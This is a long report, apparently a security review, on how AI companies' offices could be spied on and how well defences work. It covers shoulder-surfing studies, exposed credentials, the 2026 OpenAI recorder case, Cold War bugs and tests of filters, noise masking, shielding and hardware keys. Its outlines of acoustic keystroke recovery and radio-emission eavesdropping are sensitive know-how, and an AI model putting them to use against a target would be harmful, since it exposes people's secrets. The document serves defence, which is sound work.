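| What did they see? | Text, 47% | Login details, 6% |
| Why did they look? | Curiosity and boredom, 34% each | Malice, none |

The text people saw on others' screens was mostly instant messages. One respondent looked because they were bored and couldn't read a book while standing. Another looked because their own phone had run out of battery. Only two stories involved serious or unpleasant consequences.

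These results are weak evidence of how often people look at other people's screens in offices. The respondents were 25 years old on average, two-thirds were students and three-quarters were German. The drawing and its caption were also about mobile devices, which made respondents more likely to tell stories about phones on trains than about desktop monitors.

Victims' accounts also miss most cases. Of the 84 people who described looking at someone else's device, only six said the owner had noticed. A company that counts reports from its employees would therefore greatly underestimate how often other people look at their screens.

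Few studies have observed the behaviour directly. *Investigating Natural Shoulder Surfing Behavior in the Wild* (Abdrabou, Radiah and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Schneegass and colleagues fitted wide-angle cameras to people's smartphones. Another person was visible behind the user in 918 of 9,145 recorded events, or about 10%, though that person may not have been looking at the screen. To protect privacy, the participants judged the pictures themselves, and they considered 11 of 437 incidents threatening. The study had only 12 participants, but its results fit the survey's, in that opportunities to look are common and people seldom worry about them.

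People may keep using their devices even when they worry about being observed. In a 29-day diary study that Abdrabou and colleagues also review, 66% of participants thought what they were doing on their phone mattered more than preventing someone from seeing it. An engineer on a train who has to fix a failing training run may well make the same choice.

More recent surveys suggest that people still look at others' screens. In *SoK* (2024), 113 of 192 participants agreed that someone had looked at their screen, and 57 could not recall. Eighty had been both victim and observer. Nearly all, 175, considered themselves responsible for their own protection. That view suits an employer less well when the information belongs to the company. *What you think is private is no longer* (2024) notes that people more often report others seeing their messages and other content than their passwords or PINs.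 At an AI company, such messages may contain research ideas.

### Laptops in cafés and on journeys

3M also sponsored two surveys of people working outside the office. For the Ponemon Institute's *Public Spaces Survey Study* (2017), an interviewer approached more than 200 people using laptops in cafés and hotel lobbies in four American cities, and 46 agreed to talk. Forty had noticed someone looking over their shoulder at their laptop in a public place, 25 of them frequently or very frequently. Thirty-five admitted to having looked at someone else's laptop, though the question was only about looking "inadvertently".

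Before asking the questions, the interviewer read out a definition saying that organisations spend millions on computer security but do little to keep confidential data out of plain sight, which may have influenced the answers. Many people refused to take part, and they may have included those who disliked being approached by a stranger while working.

Twenty-nine of the 46 respondents said their employer had a privacy or data protection policy, but only one said it covered people looking at screens. Asked where employees were most vulnerable, 28% named aeroplanes, 28% named airports and only 7% named the office. Ponemon's testers, however, had been able to spend two hours in an office collecting information with little interference.

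3M's *Global Visual Hacking Study Reveals Alarming Data Privacy Risks for Business Travelers* (2019) reports the second survey, of business travellers. Two-thirds had noticed someone looking at their screen, and more than 30% said their employer had not taught them how to protect it. The travellers also believed that nearly one in three data breaches resulted from someone seeing information, though few would have had any way of knowing.

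People can learn as much from overheard conversations as from screens. NDTV's *Commuters Risk Data Breaches With Careless Work Habits On Public Transport* reports figures from the security company Kaspersky: 35% of respondents had heard confidential business information in phone calls on public transport, and about a quarter had heard identifiable business names and work locations.

### Curious strangers and deliberate spies

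Eiband and colleagues found no case of malice or of special equipment, but a survey like theirs would be unlikely to find one. Spies have little reason to report their operations in a questionnaire, and victims who never noticed them cannot do so. The results therefore show that most looking is idle, but they do not show that spies avoid looking at screens. The researchers did not rule out planned attacks and thought the risk might be more serious in business.

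Ponemon's experiments show that someone who sets out to collect information in an ordinary office will probably find some. Because the researchers supplied the attacker, they cannot show how many real attackers try this, or whether real attackers prefer looking at screens to stealing passwords online or recruiting an employee.

The value of a glimpse also depends on who the observer is. Someone at the next table in a café beside an AI company's office, or in the next seat at a machine-learning conference, is much more likely to understand ten lines of training code than a commuter, who would probably learn nothing from them. None of these surveys sampled AI engineers or conference-goers, so the settings where a glimpse would be most valuable are the least studied.

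### Secrets on shared screens

Programmers also show their screens on purpose, in video meetings, product demonstrations and live streams. *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming* (2020) explains that this is risky because programmers constantly switch between a code editor, a browser and a terminal, any of which may contain something private, and they cannot edit a live broadcast before people see it. Questions from the audience also make it harder to plan what will appear.

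A viewer can pause a recording on a secret that was visible for less than a second. An author writing for KBI.Media spent about three hours watching companies' demonstration videos and found 12 access keys for Amazon's cloud service, four tokens for Microsoft's, and two passwords for logging in to remote machines. All of them worked to some extent. That is about one credential every ten minutes. He did not name the companies or explain how he chose the videos, so his informal check cannot show how common such mistakes are, but it does show that some companies publish working credentials without noticing.

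Researchers have much better evidence about secrets in website code, which software can search automatically. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched live websites for access keys to just 14 service providers and found that exposure was more common than earlier work had suggested. Most of the keys entered the public code when developers' tools assembled the site, so checks of the original source files would have missed them.

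Video has been harder to search in this way, but image-reading models can now extract text from frames, and an attacker could run one on all of a company's public videos. Recordings of internal meetings are more useful to an attacker who gains access to them, because engineers have less reason to hide unreleased work from colleagues. For an outsider who only wants a working key, searching public code is still likely to be easier than reading an engineer's screen on a train.

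## Recorded cases of spying on workplaces

The best evidence of what spies do comes from operations that were discovered. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a recorder hidden in one of its San Francisco meeting rooms, and US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer. Other well-documented cases involve embassies during the Cold War and employees who photographed confidential work.

### The recorder at OpenAI

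The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises a criminal complaint, the source of most public information about the case. The complaint sets out prosecutors' allegations, not a court's findings. On or about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations.

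The device was a hidden microphone, which could have picked up typing as well as speech. Prosecutors have not alleged that anyone tried to recover keystrokes from it, and the case does not involve radio emissions from screens or cables.

According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that only executives and their assistants could reserve the room. About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools which rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. An outsider would have found it much harder to choose the right room.

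The room had no camera when someone planted the recorder, but cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan nearby on several days in September. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, according to the FBI. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* captions this footage as showing him planting the recorder, but staff had found it five days earlier.

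Prosecutors say he also left a bag in another room that day. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

It is unclear what the first recorder captured. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card, but according to the FBI agent's affidavit, quoted by Gioino, "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted". In ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI reported no sign that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That list does not include conversations, which a microphone in a meeting room would record.

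Prosecutors have since made broader allegations. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, adds that prosecutors accuse him of photographing confidential files and uploading files to Dropbox. That many recordings would hardly fit into the two days before staff found the recorder. If the allegation is correct, the recording probably went unnoticed for longer than that, perhaps with other equipment.

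### The defence and the proceedings

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the charge, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or with stealing trade secrets, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

Much of the argument in court has been about whether he would flee. Prosecutors point to his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family about AI projects in Saudi Arabia, and to one-way tickets there for 12 October. His wife and son left the country soon after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official arranged.

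His lawyers offer ordinary explanations. They argue that he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, according to Ortutay and Marcelo's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). The couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and his US citizenship interview was scheduled for November. The lawyers also say that the military official married into his wife's family and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

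Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. The defence asked again in November, stating that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). On 24 November Tse approved his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

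The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and a hearing on the motion was due on 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with the terms of his release. Constantin (2026), in *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, reports that the trial will start on 20 January 2027 and that the judge was concerned that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should.

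A conviction would establish that Alfozan used the recorder or tried to, but not that he was working for a government, which the charge does not require prosecutors to prove.

### Bugged typewriters in Moscow

In the best-documented theft of typed text, the KGB hid electronic implants in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad, starting in 1976. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found the first implant on 23 July 1984, during an investigation called Project GUNMAN. By then the operation had lasted eight years, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2023).

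A Selectric prints with a metal ball that turns and tilts to a different position for each character. The implant sensed the movement of the parts that set this position, stored the results and sent them by radio in short bursts to a nearby listening post. Some characters remained ambiguous, and according to Crypto Museum, the Soviets used probability to recover the text. Modern attacks that use keyboard sounds resolve ambiguous letters in much the same way.

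Project GUNMAN was a real case of keystroke inference, but the signal came from a device inside the typewriter, so the Soviets did not have to recover faint sounds or stray radio waves from across a street. But they needed access to the machines, which they probably got while the typewriters passed through Soviet customs.

American investigators knew for years about an antenna hidden in the embassy's chimney but could not work out what it was receiving, as Boing Boing recounts. The breakthrough came when French officials reported finding a similar implant in a teleprinter at one of their own embassies. The Americans then shipped 11 tons of equipment home from Moscow for examination. Horsfall (2020), in *Project GUNMAN*, notes that they had to replace anything with a keyboard without alerting the Soviets.

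The implants were hard to find even in a laboratory. The NSA took tens of thousands of X-rays before a technician noticed a small coil of wire in a typewriter's on/off switch. The Soviets could also control the implants from outside the building, so they could have switched them off during an inspection. A radio search would have missed an implant that was not transmitting.

The extent of the damage was never clear. The typewriters could have exposed anything from routine memos to highly classified documents, and one intelligence expert said in 1985 that nobody knew how many secrets the Soviets had obtained. An AI company that found a keyboard implant after several years would have a similar problem, because it would have to reconstruct what people had typed.

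### A carved seal and other state operations

An earlier Soviet bug captured speech. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the study of his residence until 1952, when American technicians found a microphone inside it.

The Great Seal bug had no battery and no wires. Soviet operators beamed a radio wave at it from outside. Speech made a thin membrane inside the bug vibrate, which altered the reflected wave, and the operators recovered the conversation from that wave. The bug gave off no signal when nobody was beaming radio waves at it, so inspectors could not detect it then with a radio receiver. The first warning came by chance in 1951, when a British radio operator in Moscow overheard American voices on the air. *RadKey*'s tag under the desk applies the bug's principle to typing.

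The Soviets also bugged the embassy's new office building. The United States began constructing it in 1979 but eventually rejected it because it was full of listening devices, according to *Learning from the Enemy*, the NSA's history of Project GUNMAN by Sharon Maneki.

Two British operations came closer to the passive attacks that researchers test in laboratories. Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5, described both in his 1987 memoirs, so these accounts are one man's recollection. In 1956, technicians placed a microphone near a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London, and codebreakers worked out its settings from the clicks of its wheels. Between 1960 and 1963, MI5 tapped the French embassy's telegraph cable and found that a faint copy of the unencrypted text was leaking onto the line alongside the coded message. Britain used this compromising emanation for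 nearly three years.

These governments had advantages that a spy outside an AI company's office might lack. In Moscow, the Soviet state controlled the customs service, the building workers and the surrounding buildings. A foreign intelligence service operating in San Francisco would control none of these and would risk arrest. It would have more of these advantages in its own country, where it could target an AI company's office or an engineer staying in a hotel.

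### Employees who photograph their work

Employees can also take secrets by photographing a screen they are allowed to read. A well-known recent example involves TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over secrets from its 2-nanometre manufacturing process, then its most advanced. One of the three had moved to Tokyo Electron, a TSMC equipment supplier.

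Prosecutors alleged that, between late 2023 and early 2025, this man repeatedly asked the other two, who still worked at TSMC, for confidential information and photographed what they showed him. He allegedly wanted to help Tokyo Electron's etching machines qualify for the new production lines. According to press reports at the time, the employees opened files on company laptops outside the office. TSMC said it had detected unauthorised activity during routine monitoring.

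If an employee copies a file to a memory stick or emails it, the company's software can record or block the transfer. Photographing the screen with a personal phone creates no such record, although the system may still log that the employee opened the file. In a case like TSMC's, unusual file access can therefore expose the employee even though the company cannot detect the camera.

The prosecutions over Apple's abandoned self-driving car project are weaker examples. In January 2019, US prosecutors charged Jizhong Chen, an Apple engineer, with stealing trade secrets. A colleague had reported seeing him take photographs in a restricted work area. Apple then searched his personal computer and, according to the complaint, found more than 2,000 confidential files and about a hundred photographs from inside an Apple building. Most of the material was copied files rather than photographs.

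Cameras played no comparable part in the other two Apple cases. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing a trade secret, after transferring files and removing hardware from a laboratory. Prosecutors charged Weibao Wang in 2023, accusing him of taking source code.

The known thefts at AI companies also involve copying. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. They alleged that he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Among AI developers, the closest known parallel to the TSMC case is the claim that Alfozan photographed confidential files, which no court has yet ruled on.

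### How the cases came to light

The table sets out the main cases. The first three rows give the account of prosecutors or the company.

| Case | Who collected the information | Channel | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Employee | Hidden recorder | About two days for the first recorder; possibly longer in all | Staff found the recorder |
| TSMC, 2025 | Former employee, with help from two current ones | Photographs of confidential information | Up to about two years | The company's monitoring |
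| Apple, 2019 (Chen) | Employee | Photographs and copied files | Months at most | A colleague saw him taking photographs |
| Typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad | Foreign state | Implants that sensed typing | Eight years | A French tip, then X-rays |
| Great Seal | Foreign state | Microphone that needed a radio beam | About seven years | A radio operator overheard it |
| French embassy in London | Foreign state | Leaked signal on a cable | Nearly three years of use | An MI5 officer's memoirs |

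The state operations lasted much longer than the insiders' activities. States can afford better equipment, and in Moscow the operators never had to enter the room again. An employee has to open files, carry a phone or return to a hiding place, and each action gives colleagues or software another chance to detect the spying. But the difference may also reflect which cases become public, since an insider who avoided detection for eight years and then retired would not appear in the table.

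Almost all of these operations were discovered because they left something the victim could find: a recorder behind a television, a coil in a typewriter, a voice on the radio, an unusual log entry or a man with a camera. The exception is the French embassy, where MI5 read a signal that the embassy's own equipment had put on the line. The public learned of that operation because someone on the attacking side wrote a book.

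### Why silence is weak evidence

As of early December 2026, there is no widely known public case of anyone spying on an AI company by picking up radio emissions from a screen or cable, or by working out keystrokes from sound or vibration.

That absence is not very reassuring, because an antenna in the next office or a telescope across the street leaves victims almost nothing to notice. A company might eventually suspect a leak because a competitor knew too much, but it would probably blame an employee or a hacked computer first.

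A simple calculation shows how little the lack of cases can prove. If each attack independently has a probability p of becoming public, the chance that none of n attacks does so is:

chance of no public cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

Passive reception is probably far less likely to come to light than a hidden recorder, which a cleaner or technician can find, so a lack of public cases is weaker evidence against it. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose half of all hidden recorders eventually come to light. Five such operations would then produce no public case only about 3% of the time, so a lack of cases would be fairly good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If only one passive attack in a hundred comes to light, a hundred attacks would produce no public case about 37% of the time, and it would take roughly 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

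Victims who do discover an operation may also keep quiet. A company may fear embarrassment or lawsuits, and a government may not want the spy to know what it has found. The American public learned of the bugged typewriters from a television report in March 1985, eight months after the NSA found the first implant. The United States kept the Great Seal bug secret for eight years before displaying the carving at the United Nations in 1960.

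Attackers can keep their secrets for much longer. The public had known for decades that the Soviets bugged American buildings, but Schneier (2022) wrote in *Cold War Bugging of Soviet Facilities* that he was seeing details of American bugging of the Russians for the first time. The Americans had put devices in foundations, ceilings, security cameras and cars. If a state began collecting emissions from an AI laboratory today, the public might not learn of it until the 2060s.

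None of this shows that undiscovered attacks are common. Spies may rarely use emissions because recruiting an employee, hacking an account or hiding a microphone is easier and yields more. An employee can say which of a hundred screens is worth reading, and a recorder in the right meeting room captures explanations that never appear on a screen. Most of the known cases relied on an insider or a planted device, but that would also be true if passive attacks were frequent and harder to discover, so we can't tell from the public record which explanation is right.

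## Tests of protective measures

A company can reduce the risk of observation without knowing how often spies attempt it, but it needs to know which measures work. Product testers have measured how much privacy screens dim the view from the side, and researchers have tested masking noise against software that recovers typed text from the sound of keystrokes. Many other measures are justified by physics or common sense and have seldom been tested against an attacker who adapts.

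### Screens that narrow the view

A typical stick-on privacy filter works like a fine venetian blind. Its slats let light out towards the front and absorb light heading to the sides. Some laptops and phones have a similar function built in, which the user can switch off to show the screen to someone else. Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra phone has two sets of pixels, one with a wide beam and one with a narrow beam, and its privacy mode turns off the wide-beam set.

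The testing company UL Solutions measured the brightness of a Samsung privacy display from different angles. UBI Research's *Samsung Display’s ‘Flex Magic Pixel™’ Passes UL Solutions’ ‘Privacy Display’ Validation* reports that the display had 3.5% of its front-view brightness at 45 degrees and less than 0.9% at 60 degrees. An ordinary phone keeps about 40% of its brightness when seen from the side.

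UL Solutions measured brightness, not whether anyone could read the text. Readability also depends on the surrounding light. In privacy mode, the phone's screen reaches about 586 nits, a unit of brightness. If UL's percentages apply to the finished phone, a white page would have about 20 nits at 45 degrees and 5 at 60 degrees. If the glass also reflects 10 nits of room light, the page would look about three times as bright as black text at 45 degrees, which is often enough to read, but only one and a half times as bright at 60 degrees. In a dark room where the glass reflects 1 nit, the page would be six times as bright as the text even at 60 degrees. A camera can also use a longer exposure to brighten a dim picture. Samsung warns that some information may remain visible, depending on the angle and brightness.

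No filter can block the view from directly behind the user, because the user has to see the screen from the same angle. CRN's *HP's EliteBook 1040 G3 With Sure View Improves Worker Privacy* found HP's built-in filter very effective at 35 degrees or more off centre, but people standing behind the user could still read the screen. A camera 5 m in front of the screen and 1 m to one side of its centre line is only 11 degrees off centre. Many filters also narrow the view only horizontally, so someone standing over the user may see the screen clearly.

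Privacy screens have often made the display dimmer for the user as well. Hunt's *Leave it to Surface to do it best* traces built-in laptop filters from HP's first in 2016 to Microsoft's in 2026. The table combines his figures with measurements from Notebookcheck and Tom's Guide's *Galaxy S26 Ultra lab tests show that it's dimmer than S25 Ultra*.

| Device | Effect of privacy mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
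| HP laptop, 2018 | About 20% less battery life; option cost about $111 | Hunt |
| Later HP laptop | Brightness fell from 950 to 116 nits | Notebookcheck |
| Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra | Brightness fell from 1,209 to 586 nits | Tom's Guide |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop 8 | Brightness stayed at 500 nits; models with the feature start at $2,549.99 | Hunt |

Notebookcheck said the HP screen became too dim even for its user. Android Central's *Galaxy S26 Ultra display review* points out that the Samsung phone also loses sharpness in privacy mode because half its pixels are off. On a screen of the same design, this could make small code harder for an engineer to read.

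A screen filter may also make people less careful. In *A Two-Week In-the-Wild Study of Screen Filters and Camera Sliders*, Tjeldflaat, Romare and colleagues (2026) gave phone filters and camera covers to 22 people at a Norwegian university. After two weeks, the participants covered their screens significantly less often and felt more comfortable using their phones on public transport. Nine described dropping habits such as dimming the screen or turning away from others. The share who avoided video calls in public fell from 82% to 41%, although a filter does not stop people from overhearing a call.

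The researchers did not measure what bystanders could read and had no comparison group without filters. Their results show that participants changed their behaviour, which could leave someone worse off if the filter protects less than they believe. Eleven participants also complained of problems such as poorer touch response and face recognition, some of which came from the camera cover.

### Software that hides text or detects onlookers

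Software can also make text harder to read from farther away. HideScreen (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) breaks the picture into a fine grid that blends into the background when seen from outside the intended range. Its developers report that it protects more than 96% of text. Tang (2023) reports that Eye-Shield, which has a similar purpose, places acceptable demands on a phone's memory, processor and battery.

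Distance-based hiding suits phones better than laptops. Tjeldflaat and colleagues describe tests in which a phone stayed readable at about 30 cm but became hard to read at 60 to 90 cm. A laptop user often sits 60 cm from the screen, hardly closer than the person in the next seat. A zoom lens could also make the fine grid visible again.

Other software detects onlookers. *Privacy Intelligence* (2020) describes a tablet system that tracked where bystanders were looking and gave visible and audible warnings. According to Hunt, Lenovo was the first to build a similar function into laptops. Lenovo's version uses an infrared camera to detect a second pair of eyes, then warns the user or turns on the privacy screen. Such alerts could help, because people seldom notice someone looking at their screen.

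A face detector cannot warn about a telescope across the street, a phone held at waist height or a reflection in a window. In an open-plan office it may react to every colleague who walks past, and people tend to ignore frequent false alarms. It also needs a camera that is always on, which gives attackers another sensor to break into.

### Windows, desks, whiteboards and phones

Closed opaque blinds block cameras and telescopes completely but also remove the daylight and the view. Reflective window film lets daylight in, but it works only while the outside is brighter than the room, because the reflected daylight hides the much weaker light from inside. After dark the effect reverses, and a lit office becomes visible from the street. Frosted film works at any hour, though large writing very close to the glass may still show through.

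Turning a desk so that the user's back is to a solid, opaque wall removes the view over the shoulder at no expense beyond the move. There should also be no window or shiny cabinet in front of the user that reflects the screen. Smaller text helps because halving the height of the letters halves the distance from which a given lens can resolve them, but it also tires the user's eyes.

Clearing desks removes paper but leaves the screens, where Ponemon's testers found about half of the sensitive items. Wiping a whiteboard after a meeting hides the writing from later visitors but not from someone watching during the meeting. If anyone photographs the board before it is wiped, a copy of the secret remains on their phone.

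A ban on phones removes cameras, microphones and motion sensors, including those in phones that an attacker has secretly taken over. The ban is hard to enforce, however. Most of Ponemon's testers photographed a screen openly without being challenged, so colleagues are unlikely to notice a phone in a pocket. Searches at the door would catch more phones but would take staff time and annoy employees.

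Smart glasses are harder to ban because some people wear them with prescription lenses and would need a second pair for work. Their recording light warns only people who see it and know what it means. Staff without phones need another way to receive login codes, such as a hardware key.

### Masking noise against software that adapts

Noise can hide what someone types if it makes the sounds of different keys hard to tell apart. Anand and Saxena (2019), in *A Sound for a Sound*, had a computer play masking sounds while someone typed random six-letter passwords. They tried to recover each password by combining 20 recordings from a microphone 30 cm away. Without masking, they recovered about two-thirds of the letters.

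White noise, a steady hiss, reduced the attacker's correct guesses to about two letters in six. Cleaning the recordings with ordinary audio software did not help the attacker. Knowing that a guess has exactly two letters in the right positions still narrows the possible six-letter passwords from about 309 million to 5.9 million.

Recorded key clicks, played at random every tenth of a second, hid the typed letters better than white noise did. The first real keystroke remained exposed because the computer began playing the clicks only after typing had started. Ten students rated usability out of 100, giving an average of 92 without masking, 76 with white noise and 69 with added clicks. People might accept the noise for the few seconds it takes to enter a password, but probably not for a day of writing.

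This attack was weak by current standards. Its software identified only 17% of single keypresses before any masking, and the researchers do not report retraining it on masked sounds.

Okada and colleagues ran a harder test, because their software learns each key's sound from the noisy recording itself. The table gives their scores after 400 keystrokes. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the typed text, and anything below 0.4 is a failed attack.

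| Noise at the laptop | Sensor on desk, 3 m away | Sensor on far side of wall | Google Meet call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss, 40 decibels | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Hiss, 50 decibels | 0.990 | 0.226 | 0.998 |
| Hiss, 60 decibels | 0.973 | 0.243 | 0.985 |
| Voices, 40 decibels | 0.998 | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Voices, 50 decibels | 0.990 | 0.315 | 0.990 |
| Voices, 60 decibels | 0.260 | 0.265 | 0.998 |

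Fairly quiet hiss defeated the sensor on the wall, where the vibrations were already faint. No noise in the test protected someone who typed 400 characters during a call with noise suppression switched off. The noise level needed could differ for other desks and walls.

Language models make it harder to protect typed prose with noise, because they can correct some of the keys the attacker misidentifies. *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* reports that a model adapted to the task corrected errors about as well as GPT-4o, despite being 67 times smaller. An attacker could run a model of that size without sending the recordings to an outside company.

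Changing the sound of the whole keyboard is unlikely to help. Maurya notes that his system is designed to remove differences in overall sound. A defence would therefore have to make the keys sound like one another, which is difficult without making the keyboard worse to type on.

Okada and colleagues recommend soft desk mats and vibration-absorbing pads but did not test them. *RadKey* makes a similar suggestion, but in one of its experiments a tag on a separate table still detected keystrokes through the air, so a mat would leave part of the signal. The experiment did not measure how much text an attacker could recover that way.

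### Calls and quiet rooms

Muting the microphone is free and prevents other people on a call from hearing the keys. It may not stop a malicious program on the laptop with its own access to the microphone from recording them.

Noise suppression is less certain to help. Okada and colleagues expect strong suppression to make their attack less practical, but they switched it off for their tests. Harrison and colleagues' software still worked despite Zoom's suppression after it was trained on Zoom recordings of the same laptop, so an attacker who can make recordings through the same filter may be able to work around it.

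Calling software could add false key clicks to the outgoing sound, though other participants would hear them. An attacker who had a copy of the added sound could subtract it, so the clicks would have to be unpredictable. Nobody appears to have tested this defence against software trained on calls with added clicks.

A well-soundproofed room protects speech as well as typing. A wall that reduces sound by 25 decibels lowers a 60-decibel conversation to 35 decibels, and someone in a quiet room next door may catch some of it. A 50-decibel reduction leaves 10 decibels, which ordinary background noise would cover. Doors, air ducts and gaps above a suspended ceiling often let through more sound than the wall does.

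A sensor touching the wall can pick up vibrations too faint to hear, so some secure rooms also feed masking noise into the walls, ducts and windows. Neither isolation nor masking noise stops a recorder inside the room, and they would probably not stop the attack that He and colleagues carried out through a MacBook's own motion sensor.

### How much shielding stops a radio eavesdropper

A metal enclosure weakens radio waves by reflecting and absorbing them. The table shows how much closer an eavesdropper would have to move, or how many frames of an unchanging screen they would have to average, to make up for the loss. The figures are based on the same free-space and averaging rules as before and on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second.

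| Shielding | Power that gets through | How many times closer the antenna must be | Frames to average instead | Time on an unchanging screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 1.7 seconds |
| 40 dB | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.8 minutes |
| 60 dB | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 million | 4.6 hours |
| 100 dB | 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 | 10 billion | 5.3 years |

The times assume that the signal would be just readable from a single frame without shielding and that the receiver stays perfectly synchronized with the screen, which is hard for more than a few seconds. In practice, 40 dB of shielding would stop most eavesdroppers who could only just read the unshielded screen. By the same arithmetic, 20 dB alone gives little protection to a page of code that stays open during a discussion.

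Openings limit how well a shielded room works. Radio waves escape through gaps around doors and panels, and a single ordinary wire through the wall can carry the signal out and radiate it on the other side. Builders therefore fit metal seals to the doors and filters to the power lines. The filters pass mains current, which alternates slowly, and block the much faster signals from screens. Glass fibre can carry data through the wall without conducting electricity.

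A shielded room typically costs tens of thousands of dollars or more. Its door seals wear out and need regular testing, and mobile phones do not work inside. Shielding individual computers instead can, by Kuhn's estimate, cost more than the computers themselves.

Distance protects equipment at no extra cost if the company already controls the surrounding space. In open air, keeping the eavesdropper ten times farther away has the same effect as the weakest shield in the table. A company that rents the neighbouring offices, or puts its most sensitive desks in the middle of the floor, gets part of this benefit. Short, undamaged, well-shielded cables also help, because cables are often the main antenna.

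Changing how text is displayed can weaken the signal a screen leaks. In 1998, Kuhn and Ross Anderson published fonts with slightly softened vertical edges. Users hardly noticed the difference, but the text largely disappeared from the eavesdropper's picture, because monitors of the time leaked mainly at sharp changes in brightness. Leaks from digital cables depend on bit patterns, so soft edges are a less reliable protection there.

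For digital cables, Kuhn proposed adding small random changes to each pixel's colour. The pattern must stay the same for as long as the text does, because averaging frames would remove a pattern that changed with every frame. Averaging strengthens a fixed pattern together with the text. A neural network trained on such pictures might still learn to remove some of the pattern.

Encrypting the cable signal with a secret key would be stronger than DisplayPort's scrambling, which follows a public rule. But the screen must still decrypt the picture before showing it, so its internal wiring could still leak.

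### Logins that resist observation

A password is valuable to an observer because it works for anyone who types it. A hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer or touches a phone, removes that value by proving that the person logging in has the device. When an employee registers the key, it creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private one and gives the public one to the service. At each login the service sends a new random number, called a challenge, and the key returns:

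response = signature(private key, challenge, web address)

The service uses the public number to check that the response is genuine. Someone who recorded the whole exchange could not reuse it, because the next login has a different challenge. The response also includes the web address, which makes it useless to a fake site. A passkey uses the same method but usually stores the private number on a phone or laptop, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

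| Login method | What an observer can capture | How the attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | The password | From anywhere, until someone changes it |
| Password and six-digit code | Both | Usually within about 30 seconds to a few minutes |
| Password manager | The master password, when the user types it | With a copy of the stored passwords, or access to the account or device |
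| Hardware key with PIN | The PIN | Only with the key itself |
| Passkey unlocked by fingerprint | Nothing typed | Not at all |

The best-known field result concerns fake login pages. Google, which had more than 85,000 employees, told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it had had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since it began requiring hardware keys in early 2017. This result does not test physical observation, but a password stolen that way also fails without the key, provided the service accepts no weaker method. Otherwise, an attacker may use a forgotten backup password or persuade the help desk to reset the account.

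Hardware keys can leak the secrets they store. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab extracted a private key from the radio emissions of a YubiKey, a popular model. He needed physical possession of the device and about €11,000 of laboratory equipment. The manufacturer had already changed the software in newer keys, but owners cannot update older ones. Most keys cost less than $100, so replacing them is cheap compared with shielding a room.

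Password managers protect against listening mainly because they fill in passwords without any typing. He and colleagues' results show that making passwords random is not enough if someone still types them. *RadKey* suggests an on-screen keyboard that rearranges its keys. This would stop an attacker from learning a password from keystrokes, but anyone watching the screen could see it.

*RadKey* also suggests typing false characters, but this may not work if the user then deletes them, because Okada and colleagues' software can learn to recognise the Backspace key.

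Programs can use access keys that expire quickly. A key photographed at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour key and 45 days for a 90-day key. An attacker with automatic software can do a lot in 30 minutes, so some systems also make the key work on only one machine. Short-lived keys need a reliable system for issuing replacements, and a failure in that system can interrupt a long training run.

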